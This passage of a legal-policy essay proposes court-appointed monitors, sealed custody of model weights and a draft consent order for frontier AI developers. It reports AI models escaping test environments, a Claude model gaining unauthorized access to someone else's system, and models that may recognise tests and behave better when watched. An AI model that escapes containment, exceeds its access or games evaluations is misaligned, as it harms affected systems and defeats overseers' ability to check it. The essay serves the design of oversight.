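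Google also wanted its lawyers to see all the outside information the committee considered. On May 29, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) generally limited their access to what the committee relied on for the main points of a recommendation. Mehta worried that wider access would deter outsiders from speaking freely. He added that Google had cited no authority entitling a defendant that has already lost to the same disclosure it would get in discovery.

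A monitor at an AI developer would have a similar problem, because many of the best sources would be the developer's own engineers. The court's order could let them speak to the monitor in confidence and leave the judge to decide whether the developer needs to know who made an accusation in order to answer it.

### What OpenAI promised two states, and what Illinois will require

OpenAI grew out of a charity, so it needed California's and Delaware's attorneys general to accept its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. In October 2025 both agreed not to block it, in return for these terms among others:

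- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, stays off the company's board but can observe its meetings and see its information.

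The committee can stop a release without asking a judge, which most court monitors can't do. But it belongs to a nonprofit that held about a quarter of the company's shares after the restructuring, and nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. Its power to stop releases also wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

California set its terms for OpenAI in a memorandum of understanding, and Delaware set its terms in a statement that it did not object. Neither document is a court order, so if OpenAI broke the terms, a state would probably have to sue and win an order before a judge could hold the company in contempt.

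Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, even if no one sues them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require such audits. The audits could give judges regular evidence, but a yearly audit is slow for a company that releases several models a year. Auditors will also find it easier to check whether a developer followed its safety framework than whether the framework was good.

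### Whether monitors change what companies do

There seems to be no strong test of whether corporate monitors work. The companies that get them tend to be serious offenders, so comparing their later conduct with that of other companies is weak evidence of a monitor's effect. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Justice Department had no measures of whether its settlements with companies, some of which included monitors, helped fight corporate crime.

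Experiments with other kinds of outside checks are more encouraging. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had picked at random for safety inspections with 409 similar ones that it hadn't. Injuries fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a change in how pollution auditors are paid in a two-year experiment at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particulates, when 59% did. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and their plants cut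 pollution. A court could copy much of this by choosing the monitor itself and having the developer pay into a court account.

Supervision failed badly at the California utility PG&E. One of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010 and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company of safety crimes, and in 2017 a judge put it on five years' probation with a monitor. The next year, a worn hook on an old PG&E transmission tower broke and started the Camp Fire, and the company later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The monitor had at first focused mainly on gas, not power lines. As the probation ended, William Alsup, the judge who supervised it and later handled the Anthropic piracy case, wrote that PG&E remained "a continuing menace to California."

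The medical device maker Biomet settled foreign bribery charges in 2012 and accepted a monitor, but it repeated the offense by continuing to use a Brazilian distributor it knew had paid bribes. In 2017 its successor, Zimmer Biomet, agreed to pay about $30 million and take on another monitor.

The PG&E case supports letting a monitor look broadly for hazards, but a remedy has to fit the wrong, so a judge can't order a monitor to fix everything. As a compromise, a court could let the monitor report any serious hazard it finds but punish only breaches of specific duties.

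### Whether anyone can certify a frontier model

A monitor can check whether a developer encrypted its weights or responded to an alarm, but establishing that a frontier model is safe is much harder.

Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models acting against its intentions) was low. Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with this as a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

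The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The review was also fairly light, relying only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

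If the main argument for a model's safety is that it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that argument weakens with each more capable model. A court therefore could not treat approval of one model as approval of the next, or even of the same model after substantial further training.

METR had much better access for its next assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Sealing such evidence would let a judge read it but keep it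 from outside experts who might spot a mistake.

METR has drawn some of its confidence from evidence that exists only after a model's release. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that it did not adequately support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. The report relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarizing the results. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same model, METR says it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public.

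An order that requires approval before any release would take that evidence away. A judge could recover some of it by allowing a staged release, first to a few hundred monitored customers and then to everyone if nothing serious happens. But a small group might never ask for the kind of help that reveals a problem.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and training may have taught models to do well on the available tests. Anthropic concedes in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

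Suppose that 5% of the models submitted for approval are dangerous, and that a test fails 80% of those and 10% of the safe ones. A model that passes then has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models often recognize the test and behave well, so that it fails only 20% of them, the chance is 4.5%, barely below the original 5%. Even when the test fails 80% of dangerous models, about 70% of the models it blocks are safe.

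A court should therefore ask outside evaluators to confirm specific test results rather than certify that a model is safe. An evaluator can swear that it tried a list of routes out of a test environment and found them all closed, or that a filter blocked 99% of a stated set of attacks. If the order requires a certificate of safety, an honest evaluator may have to refuse, which turns the order into a ban, while a less careful one might sign.

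Outside review can uncover problems even when the reviewer doesn't certify anything. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August 2026, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to someone else's system. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

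Simple, regular checks might catch other failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, reports that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in a classifier for chemical and biological misuse. A monitor who sent a few forbidden prompts through every filter each week might have found the gap sooner.

### Keeping weights under seal

A judge may want to stop everyone from using a model without losing the evidence that deletion would destroy. In a copyright case, the judge could impound the weights under section 503(a). Elsewhere, sealed custody would have to rest on the court's general equitable powers or on the parties' agreement. It might work like this:

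1. The developer encrypts one copy of the weights, along with the software needed to run them, and records the file's hash.
2. A standard method called secret sharing splits the key into five parts. Any three parts rebuild the key, while two reveal nothing about it.
3. The developer, the plaintiff's expert, the court's custodian, a government laboratory and a university each take one part.
4. The custodian checks that the copy opens and the model runs.
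5. The developer deletes its other copies and swears that it has done so.
6. The custodian stores the encrypted copy offline at two sites. It stays closed unless the judge signs an order stating who may use it, for what and for how long.

The fourth step is easy to skip. In 2018 the blood-testing company Theranos gave prosecutors an encrypted copy of its laboratory database and then dismantled the original system. Nobody could open the copy because a key was missing, so years of patients' test results were lost as evidence.

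If each keyholder has an independent 2% chance per year of losing their part to a thief, the chance that thieves get at least three parts in a year is about one in 13,000. They would still need the encrypted file. The estimate fails if several keyholders use the same cloud company, because one break-in might then give thieves three parts.

Sealed custody works better as a temporary measure during an appeal or investigation than as permanent storage. Like deletion, it leaves the developer free to train a similar model. The judge should set a date for deciding whether to return the weights, keep them sealed or destroy them, and should make the developer pay the storage costs in advance in case it closes.

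### A draft order for an escaped agent

Suppose a San Francisco developer's agents get out of a safety test and break into a hospital supplier's servers. California's attorney general sues over careless testing, and the two sides agree to a consent order:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model that solves at least half of the hacking tasks listed in the order, and any later version that the company makes by training it further |
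| Monitor | The judge picks a monitor who owns no shares in AI developers and hasn't worked for one in the past three years. The company pays into a court account |
| Test environments | A named laboratory must try every listed route to the internet, including DNS, and find it closed before a covered model may run code there |
| Alarms | Someone with authority to stop the test must see each serious alert within 30 minutes. If that person lets the test continue, the monitor must receive written reasons within a day |
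| Automatic stop | If a covered model reaches an outside system without permission, the company stops all tests in that environment. It may restart when the monitor confirms the repair, or after ten days without an objection. If the monitor objects, the judge decides |
| Work that continues | Security repairs, monitoring, and training that only makes a deployed model harder to misuse. The company tells the monitor within two days |
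| Access | Logs, test scores, incident reports, private interviews with staff, and test prompts on the company's own machines. The monitor may not copy weights |
| Reports | Confidential reports go to the judge and the attorney general every three months, and within a day of an escape. A public summary leaves out unfixed vulnerabilities and the names of staff who raised concerns |
| Penalties | $5 million for each day of a breach, rising to $20 million after a week |
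| Expiry | Two years, plus one more if the attorney general proves a serious breach in the last six months |
| Changes | Either side may ask the judge to replace an outdated test or remove a duty that blocks safety work. An agreed change takes effect when the judge signs it |

These terms would have changed little about how OpenAI handled the September 2026 escape, when reviewers received the alert well within the 30-minute limit. OpenAI would have had to stop other tests in the same environment and wait for the monitor to check the repair, but ChatGPT could have kept running.

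The draft order might have changed the outcome of the Hugging Face break-in. It would have required the on-call staff who let the test continue after an early alert to give the monitor their reasons by the next day. Someone outside the company would then have had nearly three weeks to question the decision before the incident peaked.

The ten-day rule deliberately favors the developer, since otherwise a monitor's illness could halt the developer's testing. But an overworked monitor might let a dangerous test restart, so the judge should make sure that the court account pays for enough engineers. At OpenAI's mid-2026 revenue, the starting penalty would be about 7% of a day's income. A company would notice that, but the higher rate would matter more to one racing to release a model.

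California judges can change an injunction if the facts or the law have changed materially, or if justice requires it. The developer will probably need such a change, because hacking tests go out of date within months. But it would have to persuade the judge first, whereas a company can rewrite a voluntary policy by itself. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reprints a complaint that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

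### Objections

The monitor may grow too close to the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers with a flat no, citing METR's small staff, its social ties to employees of AI companies (which METR discloses), and Anthropic's power to revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team is getting employee-like access and accepts that evaluators should not own shares in a developer they assess. A court order would stop the company from revoking the monitor's authority. The social ties are harder to avoid, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them know each other.

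Rivals can also influence supervision. *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for the Google committee, has a contributor who works for DuckDuckGo, which runs a competing search engine. This is not improper, and rivals often know the most about a defendant's products. But an AI developer in a similar role could push for tests that its own models happen to pass.

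Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. When a judge appointed a monitor for Apple in 2013 after finding that it had conspired to raise e-book prices, Apple objected to a $138,432 bill for the first two weeks. A monitor's staff of twenty engineers, at $1 million each, would cost $20 million a year. Anthropic took in that much every two hours and 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The same bill might bankrupt a startup, so a judge would have to impose fewer duties on it or appoint a part-time monitor.

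Courts are slow compared with AI development. Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024 but did not settle what the company could read of the committee's sources until May 2026. Courthouse News reports that he is also wary of ruling on minor disputes. If an agent has escaped, even a week's wait for a hearing could be too long, so the draft order makes the first stop automatic and has the judge hear only arguments about restarting.

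Thieves also target supervisors. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information but counted both incidents as near misses.

An evaluator that works with several companies collects secrets from all of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which assessors saw non-public information and raw chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before answering. Keeping the weights on the developer's machines limits what a thief could steal from a monitor, but the monitor's notes on unfixed weaknesses would still be valuable.

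The hardest objection to answer is that a judge who sets rules for testing AI agents is acting as a regulator. The developer's consent removes much of the legal difficulty, but the rules still bind only one company, and a judge in another state could write different ones for its closest rival. A judge who can't assess an expert monitor's technical recommendation will usually follow it, and the monitor then makes policy without answering to voters. The draft order limits this by giving the monitor facts to check, such as whether a route to the internet is closed. Nobody has a comparable test for how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, and a legislature is better placed than a judge to decide that.
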